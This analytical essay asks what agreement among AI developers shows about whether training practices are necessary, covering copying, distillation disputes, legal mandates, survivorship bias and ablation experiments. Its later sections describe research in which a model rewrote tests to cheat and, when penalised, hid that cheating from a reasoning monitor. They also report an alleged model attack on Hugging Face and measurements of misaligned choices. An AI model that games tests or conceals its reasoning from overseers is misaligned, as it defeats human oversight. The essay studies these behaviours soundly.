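Treating related cases as independent can produce large errors. In *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023) simulated data on 236 nations in which two variables had no effect on each other, but nearby nations had similar values of both. When the similarity was strong, ordinary regressions found a relationship in up to 77 per cent of the simulated datasets, against the 5 per cent expected by chance. They also reanalysed 12 published correlations between nations. Half were compatible with no association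 once they controlled for how close the nations were in geography and language.

One remedy is to study only cases that are not closely related. Anthropologists compiled a standard sample of 186 cultures for this purpose, although some links between the cultures remain. Doing this with AI developers might leave two or three, so it is more practical to keep them all and estimate how much independent evidence each one adds.

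### Inherited traits and repeated evolution

Biologists have a similar problem with traits that many species share. All living birds have feathers, but according to *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, their last common ancestor already had them, so thousands of species count as one case of feathers evolving. Light-detecting organs, by contrast, evolved in at least 49 separate lineages of animals, according to *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* (Orgogozo 2015). Biologists call this convergent evolution, and it is much better evidence than shared inheritance that a trait solves a common problem.

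Even convergence doesn't prove necessity. Orgogozo warns that biologists tend to pick striking examples and then guess at the cause. Many animals in snowy places have evolved white bodies, apparently for camouflage, but the snow flea lives on snow and is dark, so an animal can evidently live there without being white.

Nearly all life uses the same genetic code, the rules by which cells translate genes into proteins, though other codes would probably have worked too. Koonin (2017), in *Frozen Accident Pushing 50*, notes that there are more than 10⁸⁴ possible codes and that billions of them would limit the damage from errors better than the standard one does. Biologists have also altered the code substantially in bacteria, and the bacteria survived. In 1968 Francis Crick suggested that the code was a "frozen accident", meaning that all life inherited it from one ancestor and that changing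 it later would have disrupted too many proteins at once. The known natural variants differ from the standard code in only one or two assignments each.

A company may keep a training recipe because switching is expensive, even if a newcomer could do equally well with another. For example, a company that copied a recipe in 2023 may since have built its annotation tools and tests around it. Years of continued use are therefore weak evidence that the recipe is necessary, unless the company has seriously considered changing it.

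The first successful method can also crowd out later ones. Only two ways of getting energy from light are known to have evolved, and *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* argues that this may be because those two kept a third from becoming established, not because a third was hard to evolve. In AI, people publish datasets and software that fit the first popular method, which puts any rival method at a disadvantage.

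### How developers come to agree

DiMaggio and Powell (1983), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, asked why organisations in the same field become so similar. They described three processes: coercion, which they linked to dependence on others; imitation, which they linked to uncertainty about goals and technology; and professional norms, which they linked to the growth of professions. All three processes are at work among AI developers.

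A company that can't afford dozens of large training runs doesn't know which steps of a rival's published recipe matter, so its safest course is to copy them all. Any unnecessary steps then spread along with the necessary ones.

Distillation is a more direct form of imitation, because the copier needs only the other model's outputs. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt that summer to extract its models' hidden reasoning. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*,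 OpenAI attributed a core cluster of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but couldn't tell whether one actor was behind all of it.

The accusations are disputed. Moonshot had denied in July that it made Kimi K3 by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected similar allegations from the US government and called distillation a widely used, neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Anthropic agrees that distillation is legitimate in itself but objects to rivals doing it without permission.

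Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and a count of exchanges doesn't show how many were used to train a finished model. Still, the reports are a good reason not to treat Claude and MiniMax's models as separate evidence about how to train a coding model.

Developers that are not independent cases for one practice may still be separate evidence about another, so independence has to be judged separately for each practice. According to Anthropic, the campaigns targeted skills such as coding, reasoning and tool use, and models distilled in this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. A MiniMax model might therefore have learned coding from Claude and refusals from MiniMax's own training. DeepSeek's case is less clear, because Anthropic says DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against set criteria, as a reward model would, and some of Claude's standards may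 have entered DeepSeek's training that way.

Professional norms spread when people change employers. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential method for training on human comparisons. One of them, Dario Amodei, left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all building partly on one team's work when they trained language models on human comparisons.

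Data suppliers can have a similar effect. Scale AI, for example, has sold labelled data to OpenAI, Google and Meta. If a supplier trains its annotators to prefer a certain kind of refusal, several customers may end up with models that refuse in that way, though none of them chose it.

Customers exert mild coercion on developers, who depend on them for income. A bank that is used to one assistant may expect the next to handle confidential data and risky requests in the same way. If every developer complies, their shared practice is evidence only about what sells.

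### When the law requires the practice

Law is the clearest case of coercion. Since August 2023, China has required generative AI services offered to its public to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content such as calls to subvert the state. A provider that discovers prohibited output must stop it and fix the fault, and the rules list further training as one way to do so.

If DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai all trained their models to avoid certain political subjects, their agreement would show that Chinese law affects how developers train models. It would not show whether a capable model needs such training. In a likely example of the law's effect, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek used Claude to write "censorship-safe" answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to avoid such topics.

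If every developer obeys a law that requires a practice, they will all use it whether or not it is technically necessary. Someone who thought it 50 per cent likely to be necessary should therefore still think so, however many developers use it. Copying weakens the evidence less, because the company that everyone copied may have chosen the practice freely.

If a law requires a particular training choice, an observer has to look at developers outside its reach to learn whether that choice is technically necessary. Even some of those developers may follow the law because they train one model for several countries. But if a law only banned certain outputs and allowed filters, and every company still complied by training, that shared choice would be some evidence about which method works.

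### The calculation with copying

Let c be the probability that all n developers follow one source, and suppose that otherwise each chooses separately. As before, p is the chance that a developer would use the practice if it were optional. Then:

P(all n agree, if the practice is optional) = c × p + (1 − c) × pⁿ

The first term is the chance that the developers all follow one source and that source happens to use the practice. The second is the chance that they choose separately and still agree. With p = 0.5, n = 5 and c = 0.6, the sum is 0.3 + 0.0125 = 0.3125. An observer who starts at even odds should then be about 76 per cent sure that the practice is necessary (1/(1 + 0.3125)).

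The next table keeps p at 0.5 and varies c. The last column gives the number of fully independent developers whose agreement would be equally strong evidence.

| Chance of a single source (c) | Confidence after 5 developers | Limit with any number of developers | Equivalent independent developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 100% | 5 |
| 0.1 | 93% | 95% | 3.7 |
| 0.3 | 85% | 87% | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 76% | 77% | 1.7 |
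| 1 | 67% | 67% | 1 |

Even a small chance of copying, such as c = 0.1, makes five developers worth fewer than four independent ones. At c = 0.6, a thousand developers would raise the observer's confidence less than one percentage point more than five would, because the first term doesn't shrink as the group grows. Adding a developer helps mainly if its connection to the others is weak enough to lower c.

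Agreement among the developers is a reason to suspect copying. If the practice is optional and all five agree, the chance that they followed one source rises from 60 per cent to 96 per cent (0.3 ÷ 0.3125).

The formula assumes that either everyone follows one source or nobody does. Real developers are more likely to form clusters. If the observer knows the clusters, it is simpler to count each cluster as one developer. Five developers who follow two separate sources then count as two, which gives 1/(1 + 0.5²), or 80 per cent.

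### Signs of independence

Nobody can measure c directly, but several kinds of evidence bear on it.

Dates are the easiest evidence of independence to check. A developer that used a practice before anyone else had published it can't have copied it from a publication, although a new employee could still have brought it from another company. Late adoption is weaker evidence that a developer copied, since a company may take years to discover a practice for itself. If many companies adopt a practice just after a law takes effect, the law is the likely cause.

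The reasons a developer gives for a choice also help show whether it counts as an independent case. A company adds evidence of its own if it reports an experiment it ran whose result could have gone the other way, but not if it only cites a rival's paper.

Whether a developer has tried alternatives also matters. If a company copies a practice, later tests three substitutes and then goes back to the original, its decision to keep the practice is at least partly independent, even though its decision to adopt it wasn't.

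The details often reveal when discoveries were made separately. Orgogozo describes a survey of 13 populations of stickleback fish with reduced pelvises. Nine were missing DNA from the same region, but the breaks were in different places, so the losses must have happened separately. The other four had no such loss, so it wasn't necessary for a reduced pelvis.

Shared arbitrary details are evidence that developers' choices were not independent. Necessity might explain why two companies both train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but it wouldn't explain why both models refuse in the same odd phrase. Crick reasoned similarly when he took the universality of the genetic code as evidence that all life has a common ancestor.

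### Helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness

These signs can be applied to a practice that looks universal, training for helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. Chalkidis surveyed the documents behind six series of models and found that every developer trained for all three. The six series come from five developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba), because Google makes both Gemini and Gemma. Their agreement might suggest that a company must train for all three to offer a general assistant that the public will use.

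The dates suggest that developers copied a good deal from each other. Researchers at Anthropic proposed in December 2021 that assistants should be "helpful, honest, and harmless". OpenAI's InstructGPT paper adopted these terms in March 2022 and credited Anthropic for them. Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's first Qwen models followed in July and September 2023, when the Anthropic and InstructGPT papers were already well known. Meta trained Llama 2's reward models partly on Anthropic's published comparisons, which were labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness.

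Google has the best claim to have arrived at its aims independently. In January 2022 it described LaMDA, a chat model it had trained for quality, safety and groundedness (whether reliable sources support what the model says). These aims are similar to Anthropic's, but Google divided and named them differently, and published its paper only weeks after Anthropic's.

The developers' reasons do little to show whether they chose their objectives independently. Chalkidis found that it was often unclear who had chosen the objectives, and that the companies published little or no reflection on the choice. He considers the field stagnant because it has not moved beyond the 2021 proposal. The companies may have copied their objectives, but they may also have thought them too obvious to need defending.

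The French company Mistral provides slightly more evidence about alternatives. According to Chalkidis, it limited the alignment of its reasoning model Magistral to problems with checkable answers. This shows that a developer was willing to narrow the aims of alignment, but it doesn't refute the claim, which concerns general assistants. Chalkidis left Mistral out of the main survey because the company's documents hardly discuss alignment. The survey therefore overrepresents companies that write about their aims, and these may be more alike than developers in general.

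Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta can reasonably be counted as one independent case and Google as another. Alibaba could be a third, but nothing in the dates or reasons suggests it, so two is the better estimate. Let p be the chance that a developer would make a choice even if it weren't forced, and suppose an observer starts out 50 per cent confident that it is forced. With p = 0.5, five independent cases would raise that confidence to 97 per cent, and two would raise it to 80. But p is probably much higher here, because almost any company would want its assistant to be useful, inoffensive and accurate. With p = 0.9, five cases would raise confidence to only 63 per cent, and two to 55.

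## Allowing for developers who failed, withdrew or never started

Even when corrected for copying, a count of developers includes only those visible today. Suppose that five companies once skipped adversarial training, and that each had a 20 per cent chance of lasting, the same as companies that used it. The chance that none of the five lasted is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. In that case, every remaining developer would use adversarial training, and the practice would look forced even though skipping it had not made any company more likely to fail.

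The same numbers can mislead in the other direction. On average, one of the five companies that skip adversarial training survives. If its model gets the stated result and the company passes the checks for a genuine exception, adversarial training is optional for that result. But a newcomer who has heard only of the survivor may think skipping is a safe plan, even though four in five companies that tried it failed. That failure rate doesn't show that skipping was a bad plan either, since four in five of the other companies in this example failed too.

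Lists of AI developers miss those that never started, those that started but didn't last, and those that are still working but get very little attention.

### Who could start

Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) reports that training a model on the scale of the most capable in existence could cost hundreds of millions of dollars by late 2025 and might soon cost nearly $1 billion. Anyone who wants to try an unusual training recipe at that scale first has to persuade investors. If investors prefer recipes that have already worked, the unusual ones go untried, and their absence is no evidence that they would have failed. But Axios also found that many startups founded by people who had left the big laboratories were pursuing areas the founders thought were neglected, including safety. These founders may be more willing than most to depart from the usual recipe, if they can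 raise the money.

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that how common a business practice becomes depends on the probability that firms try it and the probability that they survive after trying it. Two invented histories of 100 developers show why an observer needs to know both probabilities.

| | Started with the practice | Started without it | Lasted with it | Lasted without it |
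|---|---|---|---|---|
| History A | 90 | 10 | 18 (20%) | 2 (20%) |
| History B | 50 | 50 | 18 (36%) | 2 (4%) |

Both histories end with 18 developers that use the practice and two that don't. In history A, the practice is common only because nearly everyone started with it. In history B, developers that used it were nine times as likely to survive as those that didn't. Counting the 20 survivors can't show which history took place.

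### Who lasted

Alchian wanted to explain how an economy can look well organised even if nobody in it knows what works. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving. They were lucky, though an onlooker might call them wise. If someone moved the petrol to another road, some of the stranded travellers could set off again and would look wise instead.

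To survive, a firm has to make a profit, which requires being better than its actual competitors but not using the best possible method. Alchian compares this to a race that somebody wins even if all the runners loaf. So twenty surviving AI developers may share a mediocre practice because no rival tried a better one.

Lasting a long time doesn't prove skill either. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss a coin once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss is no longer ahead. By Alchian's figures, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years (the standard formula gives nearer 80), with one player ahead the whole time by chance. He concluded that nobody can infer anything from a firm's long survival without knowing how many firms started and what risks they took.

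Luck matters most when a practice is risky. *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (Denrell, 2003) shows that a risky practice can seem to improve performance among surviving organisations even if it makes no difference to average performance in the full population. For example, suppose that 100 developers take an untested shortcut in training and another 100 use a slow, reliable method. Half of the shortcut group build models that score 90 on some test, and the other half build models that score 10. The reliable group's models all score 50, so both groups average 50. If every developer with a score below 30 closes, the remaining shortcut developers average 90, while the reliable group still averages 50.

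The shortcut could even be harmful on average without appearing to be. If only 40 of the 100 shortcut companies had scored 90 and the other 60 had scored 10, their true average would have been 42, but the survivors would still average 90.

In this example, the shortcut is necessary for a score of 90, because no careful company reaches that score. But people who look only at the survivors will misjudge whether the shortcut is a good bet. Denrell argues that the same bias makes concentrating resources look better than spreading them. Staking nearly all of a company's computing power on one training run would be an example of concentrating resources.

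More selection doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection Is Worse*, showed that the average skill of survivors can rise and then fall as selection continues. This can happen when luck is occasionally extreme and carries over from one period to the next, so that the firms that survive longest are mainly the luckiest.

Survivor selection also changes the calculation for developers that all agree. That calculation used p, the chance that a developer would use a practice if it were optional. If only survivors are visible, p has to be the share among survivors. Let s₁ be the chance of lasting for developers that use the practice and s₀ the chance for those that don't. Then:

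p among survivors = p × s₁ / (p × s₁ + (1 − p) × s₀)

Suppose that half of all developers would use an optional practice, but that the users tend to be richer, so 60 per cent of them last, compared with 20 per cent of the others. The share of survivors using the practice is then 75 per cent. If five independent survivors all use it, an observer who started at even odds should be 81 per cent confident that it is necessary for the stated result, rather than the 97 per cent that a share of one half would give. If both groups are equally likely to last, the share among survivors remains one half.

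### Who gets talked about

Denrell points out that books and the business press concentrate on successful firms. A small developer that is still in business may therefore escape notice, even if it skipped a practice and got the result anyway. Krakovsky (2004), who interviewed Denrell for Stanford's business school, reports his joke to students that all successful executives brush their teeth. Nobody thinks toothbrushing explains their success, because everyone knows that unsuccessful executives do it too. With a less familiar habit, such as focusing on one core business, people may never check whether failed firms had it too. Some experts in "best practices" told Denrell they hadn't looked at failures because they were interested in success.

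Knowing about the bias does little to protect people from it. *When Survivorship Bias meets Superstitious Learning*, a business school professor's blog post, describes an experiment by Lifchits and colleagues in which people read about founders of very successful startups. One group read only about founders who had graduated from college and the other only about dropouts, and the researchers told both groups that the examples had been selected this way. Even so, 87 per cent of the first group bet that graduates were more likely to succeed, compared with 32 per cent of the second.

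People also tend to call the same decision visionary if it worked and reckless if it didn't, Denrell told Krakovsky. An AI company that skips a safety practice may therefore get credit for efficiency if it thrives and blame for carelessness if it fails, even if the practice had nothing to do with the outcome.

A developer that failed can still be a counterexample to the claim that a training choice is forced. If its model got the stated result without that choice in 2024, the company's closure in 2025 matters only if the claim was about staying in business. Old technical reports, published weights and former employees may therefore reveal exceptions that a list of current companies would miss.

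### When skipping a practice drives a company out

If developers went out of business because they skipped a practice, their absence does not distort the evidence, because commercial failure is what forced the practice. Agreement among the survivors is then good evidence that developers need the practice to survive commercially, though not necessarily to build a capable or safe model. In Alchian's example, travellers had to take the road with petrol, whatever their reasons for choosing it, but only for as long as the petrol stayed there.

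The reply is correct if skipping the practice caused the failures. One way to test this is to compare failure rates. Suppose that all five companies that skipped the practice have failed. If only 20 per cent of the companies that used it survived, there was a 33 per cent chance that all five would have failed anyway, so their failure needs no special explanation. If 60 per cent of the users survived, that chance was only about 1 per cent.

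Even if companies that skipped a practice failed more often, that wouldn't prove that skipping it was to blame, because poorer companies may be more likely both to skip an expensive practice and to fail. A fair comparison would match companies with similar funding that started at about the same time. There are probably too few of them for a precise answer.

Tracing how a particular company failed can help more. If customers cancelled contracts because simple attacks worked on its model, a lack of adversarial training plausibly contributed to the failure. If the company ran out of money before it had many customers, it probably didn't. A healthy developer that dropped adversarial training and kept its customers is also evidence that the practice isn't commercially necessary, as is a struggling one that adopted it and kept losing customers.

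### Companies that left frontier development

Inflection AI, founded in March 2022, made a chatbot called Pi that was meant to be emotionally intelligent. Two years later, Microsoft hired almost all of its team, including two co-founders, and licensed its technology. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority investigated and said in *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) that Inflection had failed to materially increase or sustain Pi's user numbers and would have struggled to win customers from its rivals. None of the potential business customers who had engaged with Inflection's models named a feature that made the models more attractive than established competitors' models.

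The decision's summary doesn't mention any safety choice as a cause. The CMA removed confidential material from the published text, including parts of a passage about Inflection's difficulties, so the public explanation is incomplete. But the CMA found that Pi was broadly comparable to many competitors in general intelligence and accuracy. Inflection is therefore still valid evidence about capability, even though the business didn't last. Any practice it did without was not necessary for a model at that level in early 2024.

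Adept, which developed AI that carries out written instructions on a computer, made a similar deal with Amazon in June 2024. Senator Wyden's office's *Letter to FTC, DOJ on AI Competition* cites reports that close to 66 per cent of Adept's employees went to Amazon, including the chief executive. Adept said its original plan would have required "significant attention on fundraising for our foundation models", according to GeekWire's *Amazon hires founders from well-funded enterprise AI startup Adept*. Semafor's *Investors in Adept AI will be paid back* reports that Adept's investors got their money back out of Amazon's payment.

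Hindsight could most easily distort the case of Character.AI. In 2024, Google rehired the company's founders in a $2.7 billion deal, and Character.AI then moved away from building its own large models. Its interim chief executive said it had largely given up competing with better-funded companies, according to Capital Brief's *Character.ai quits AI model race after $4b Google deal* (the headline's figure appears to be in Australian dollars). In October 2024, a mother sued the company, alleging that its chatbots had abused her 14-year-old son, who had died by suicide.

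Futurism's *Billion-Dollar AI Company Gives Up on AGI* traces Character.AI's move away from its own models to the Google deal, which came before the lawsuit. It also reports that the company had always struggled to earn revenue, while training models was extremely expensive. This history counts against the conclusion that poor safety drove Character.AI out of frontier development. The company is no longer a frontier developer, but it still runs its chatbots and now relies more on models from other developers, such as DeepSeek and Meta.

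The need for capital best explains all three exits. Staff losses are hard to separate from it, because in each case a much richer company hired the founders, but Adept and Character.AI both began their own explanations with money. The German company Aleph Alpha withdrew without such a deal, after raising over $500 million. Its chief executive said that merely having a European language model didn't justify the investment, according to The Decoder's *Aleph Alpha quits AI model race*. Companies have an incentive to give flattering reasons for leaving, and having less money than rivals is a more flattering reason than having an unsafe model. Still, nothing in these accounts suggests that a safety training choice decided the outcome.

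A company can abandon a line of models and remain an AI developer. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Amazon reportedly scales back its Nova AI models* reported that Amazon had stopped active development of most of its Nova models and closed the laboratory it had set up after the Adept deal. Amazon moved resources to another research group and continued to compete in AI. An observer who lists Amazon only as an active developer would miss whatever the abandoned models could have shown about training.

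If most of the missing developers are absent because they lacked capital, the remaining ones will be unusually rich. Their agreement on an expensive practice is then weaker evidence that the practice is forced, since they may be paying for it simply because they can afford to.

Competition could also remove developers that are too cautious. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had temporarily slowed scaling for safety reasons, including by pausing some reinforcement learning for two weeks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts this with Meta's acceleration. In November, Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and that it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build later ones. Its chief executive had recommended waiting 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a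 new AI model* (2026) attributes the shorter period to competitive pressure and investors' demands.

These pauses are decisions about pace rather than training methods, but the same selection could act on safety training choices that take extra time. If the cautious companies fell behind and left, an observer in 2030 would find only fast developers and might conclude that pausing had never been workable. That might be true commercially, but it would not show whether pausing made models safer. The best protection is to list all current developers and their practices before anyone knows which will last, and to keep following the ones that drop out.

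### Accidents that haven't happened yet

Some failures are missing from the record because they have not happened yet. Suppose that five developers skip a safety practice and each has a 5 per cent chance of a serious accident every year. The chance that all five get through two years without one is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. An observer should therefore expect two years without an accident, even though the risk is high enough that at least one of the five is likely to have one within three years.

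Years without an accident are still some evidence of safety. If each company's yearly risk were only 1 per cent, the chance of five companies going two years without an accident would be about 90 per cent. An observer who began by thinking yearly risks of 5 per cent and 1 per cent equally likely should, after those two years, lower the probability of the higher risk from 50 to 40 per cent. Ruling out a yearly risk of 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence would take 59 developer-years without an accident, or nearly 12 years for five companies. Their models would have changed many times by then, so the early years would be weak evidence of the risk at the end.

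This calculation assumes that accidents at different companies are independent. If all five rely on the same flawed method and would fail together, the chance of two years without an accident rises to 0.95², or about 90 per cent, and the observer has two years of evidence instead of ten. A serious accident might also close the company responsible, so a count of accidents has to include companies that no longer exist.

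The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in 1986. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. Challenger was lost on the Shuttle's 25th mission. The chance that all 24 earlier missions would succeed was about 79 per cent if the engineers were right and nearly 100 per cent if the managers were. Those successes were therefore weak evidence about which estimate was right, even though the two differed by a factor of a thousand.

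The flights had provided better evidence than their success rate. On some of them, hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. Officials were reassured that the erosion had gone only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed in a test, and they called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the rings weren't designed to erode at all. If a crack goes a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge, the design has failed. The bridge doesn't have a safety factor of three, because nobody knows how deep the next crack will be.

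He found similar reasoning about cracks in the turbine blades of the main engines. Aviation regulators counted a crack as a failure, but the Shuttle programme came to count only a complete fracture, so under its definition no engine had failed.

Whether AI developers have gone years without an accident also depends on the definition. They have had none if only mass casualties count, but the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face in July 2026 was one if an accident includes a model acting against the spirit of its training and harming an outside organisation. Near misses and unexpected behaviour are much more common than disasters, so we can learn more by comparing how often they occur at developers with and without a practice. The comparison would have to allow for how hard each company looks for them.

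### Disasters that would leave no observers

Some philosophers think a record with no disasters is even less informative when the disaster in question is human extinction, because no one would be left to observe it. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued that people who rely on the historical record therefore underestimate such risks ("anthropic" here refers to observers, not the company).

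In the simplest model Ćirković and colleagues use, a catastrophe has a 50 per cent chance of happening in some past period and a 10 per cent chance of leaving survivors. Out of 100 such histories, 50 have no catastrophe, and people survive in five of the other 50. People therefore exist in 55 histories, and only five of these, or about 9 per cent, include a catastrophe. The true probability, 50 per cent, is 5.5 times as high. If nobody could survive the catastrophe, nobody would ever find one in their past, so the researchers conclude that historical estimates of such risks deserve no confidence.

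Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the record of past catastrophes is a reliable guide to the risk because two effects of survival cancel out. Given survival, the past frequency tends to be too low. But survival is also evidence that the risk is low, because people are more likely to survive in a safe world than in a dangerous one. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier post by Toby Crisford, makes a similar point with a planet where catastrophes can change the colour of the sky. Across many simulated histories, observers who still see a blue sky would tend to underestimate the risk, but the colour adds nothing to what they already know from the historical record.

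A commenter on Rose's forum post (2024), also titled *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, worked through a small example. Someone who thinks the yearly risk of extinction is equally likely to be 50 or 10 per cent, and then survives a year, should lower the probability of the higher risk to about 36 per cent (0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.9)), just as they would if the event were rain. Other commenters found that some effect could remain under unusual assumptions about which observers to count, but nobody there defended those assumptions as the right ones.

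Thomas has the better argument, because it needs only the ordinary rule for updating on evidence. But a short record is still weak evidence. Two years without an accident at five developers should lower the probability that the risk is 5 per cent only from 50 to 40 per cent, whether the accident would bankrupt one company or kill everyone.

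## Testing a choice directly by leaving it out

A company that has always removed virology papers from its training text can test that choice without waiting for a rival to leave them in. It can train a second model with the papers included and see whether that model still scores at chance on the virus test. This would be an ablation of the removal step.

Two companies that make different choices about the papers also differ in their other data, their staff and their post-training, and any of these could explain why one model knows more about viruses. In an ablation, one company trains two models whose only planned difference is whether the training data includes the papers.

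If a company trains a model without a practice and still gets the result it wanted, the practice is optional at that level of capability. If the result disappears, the company has learned only that its own recipe needs the practice. Another recipe might use unlearning instead of removing training data, so the company would have to test the plausible substitutes before concluding that removal is forced.

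### Designing a fair comparison

The company should train both models on the same amount of text and give them the same post-training. If it removes a tenth of the text for the second model, it should replace that tenth with other text. Otherwise the models will differ in the amount of training text as well as its content.

Researchers also need to measure the model's overall capability. A model may stop giving dangerous answers because it has become worse at answering everything, and a test of dangerous answers alone would make that look like a success.

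Two runs of the same recipe produce different models because training involves random numbers. Suppose scores on some test vary between such runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. One run with an ingredient and one without it would then differ by 4 points or more about 16 per cent of the time, even if the ingredient did nothing. With four runs of each kind, the averages would differ that much only about 0.5 per cent of the time.

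### Penalising bad intentions

In 2025, OpenAI ran an ablation on whether to penalise a model when its chain of thought shows it planning to cheat. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues trained a model on programming tasks and rewarded it when its program passed a set of tests. The model could cheat by changing the tests, although it was instructed not to. In a second run on the same tasks, the model also had to satisfy a monitor, another language model that read only the chain of thought and checked it for signs of cheating.

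The penalised model solved more tasks honestly than the unpenalised one and cheated less overall. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and its reasoning no longer revealed the cheating. The monitor caught nearly all the cheating by the unpenalised model and almost none by the penalised one.

Baker and colleagues could see this because they had a separate way to detect cheating. They undid any changes the model had made to the tests and checked whether its program still passed. If they had relied on the monitor alone, the penalty would have appeared to eliminate cheating.

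They also tried using the monitor to filter attempts instead of to set rewards. A model was allowed up to 32 attempts at a task, and the first one the monitor accepted became its answer. From about a quarter of the way through training, the penalised model got cheating past this filter much more often than the unpenalised model, which seldom did. However, by the middle of training, the unpenalised model often used up all 32 attempts without producing one that the monitor would accept.

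In this training recipe, developers who wanted reasoning that reveals cheating had to leave out the penalty, at least after enough training. Early in training, the penalty improved the model's work without increasing its cheating. The experiment also used a model much less capable than OpenAI's best and a kind of cheating simple enough to do without writing out a plan. Baker and colleagues suggest that a developer might safely score only part of the reasoning, but they didn't test this.

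### OpenAI's unplanned experiment

OpenAI accidentally let some graders see the reasoning of several later models, which created an experiment with much weaker pressure. OpenAI offered two main pieces of evidence that the accident had done little harm, and Redwood Research reviewed both.

First, OpenAI compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that couldn't. The two groups agreed about as often as two graders that both lacked access and had slightly different instructions. Second, a score for how well monitors can use a model's reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the exposure had not affected this score. It didn't rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, so there is no matched run to compare that model with.

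Redwood Research judged that this evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about effects too small for these methods to detect. For example, if two graders who can't see the reasoning already disagree 3 per cent of the time, OpenAI could easily miss a further 1 per cent caused by seeing it. Redwood guesses that the whole training run might have involved ten trillion tokens. If graders saw the reasoning in 1.5 per cent of the run and this changed their scores 1 per cent of the time, the changed scores would cover 1.5 billion tokens.

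The accident could also have caused damage that the score doesn't measure. Suppose a model mentions a wish for power in 0.1 per cent of the affected episodes, or about one in 67,000 of all episodes (Redwood's figure is ten times too high), and the grader marks it down each time. The model might learn to leave out such remarks while the rest of its reasoning stayed as easy to monitor. Redwood estimates a roughly 3 per cent chance that the accident suppressed signs of worrying goals.

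OpenAI also described experiments in which it deliberately exposed models' reasoning. All but one affected more samples than the accidental exposure had in any released model, and the properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, did not change substantially. Redwood Research found this convincing for those properties but warned that rare remarks about a model's goals might disappear sooner.

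The accident therefore doesn't contradict the 2025 experiment. One model learned to hide its cheating under constant pressure from a monitor, while slight and occasional pressure had no visible effect on others. Nobody yet knows how much pressure it takes to do harm, so the accident doesn't show that keeping the reasoning out of the reward is optional.

### Adding stories about well-behaved AI

Internet text contains many descriptions of AI systems that deceive or disobey people, and a model might learn from them how an AI is supposed to act. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea by training four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. They trained one on ordinary text and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, which showed AI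 systems behaving badly for one version and well for the other. Filtering removed 9.3 per cent of the main pretraining text, which the researchers replaced with repeated samples of the rest.

They then gave each model thousands of situations with a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, the model was designing its successor and could make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions based on articles but not those in 1,503 questions based on textbooks. Before post-training, the models chose the misaligned action this often:

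| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples helped almost as much on the textbook questions, so the model hadn't simply memorised answers. The best model was also trained on all the usual stories about dangerous AI, so removing them wasn't necessary to reach a score of 9 per cent at this scale.

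The effect of leaving out one ingredient can also depend on the others. Filtering alone lowered the rate on the article questions by 14 percentage points, but a model with both the filter and the good examples did about as well as one with only the good examples. Leaving out the filter would therefore have a large effect in a recipe without the good examples and almost none in a recipe with them.

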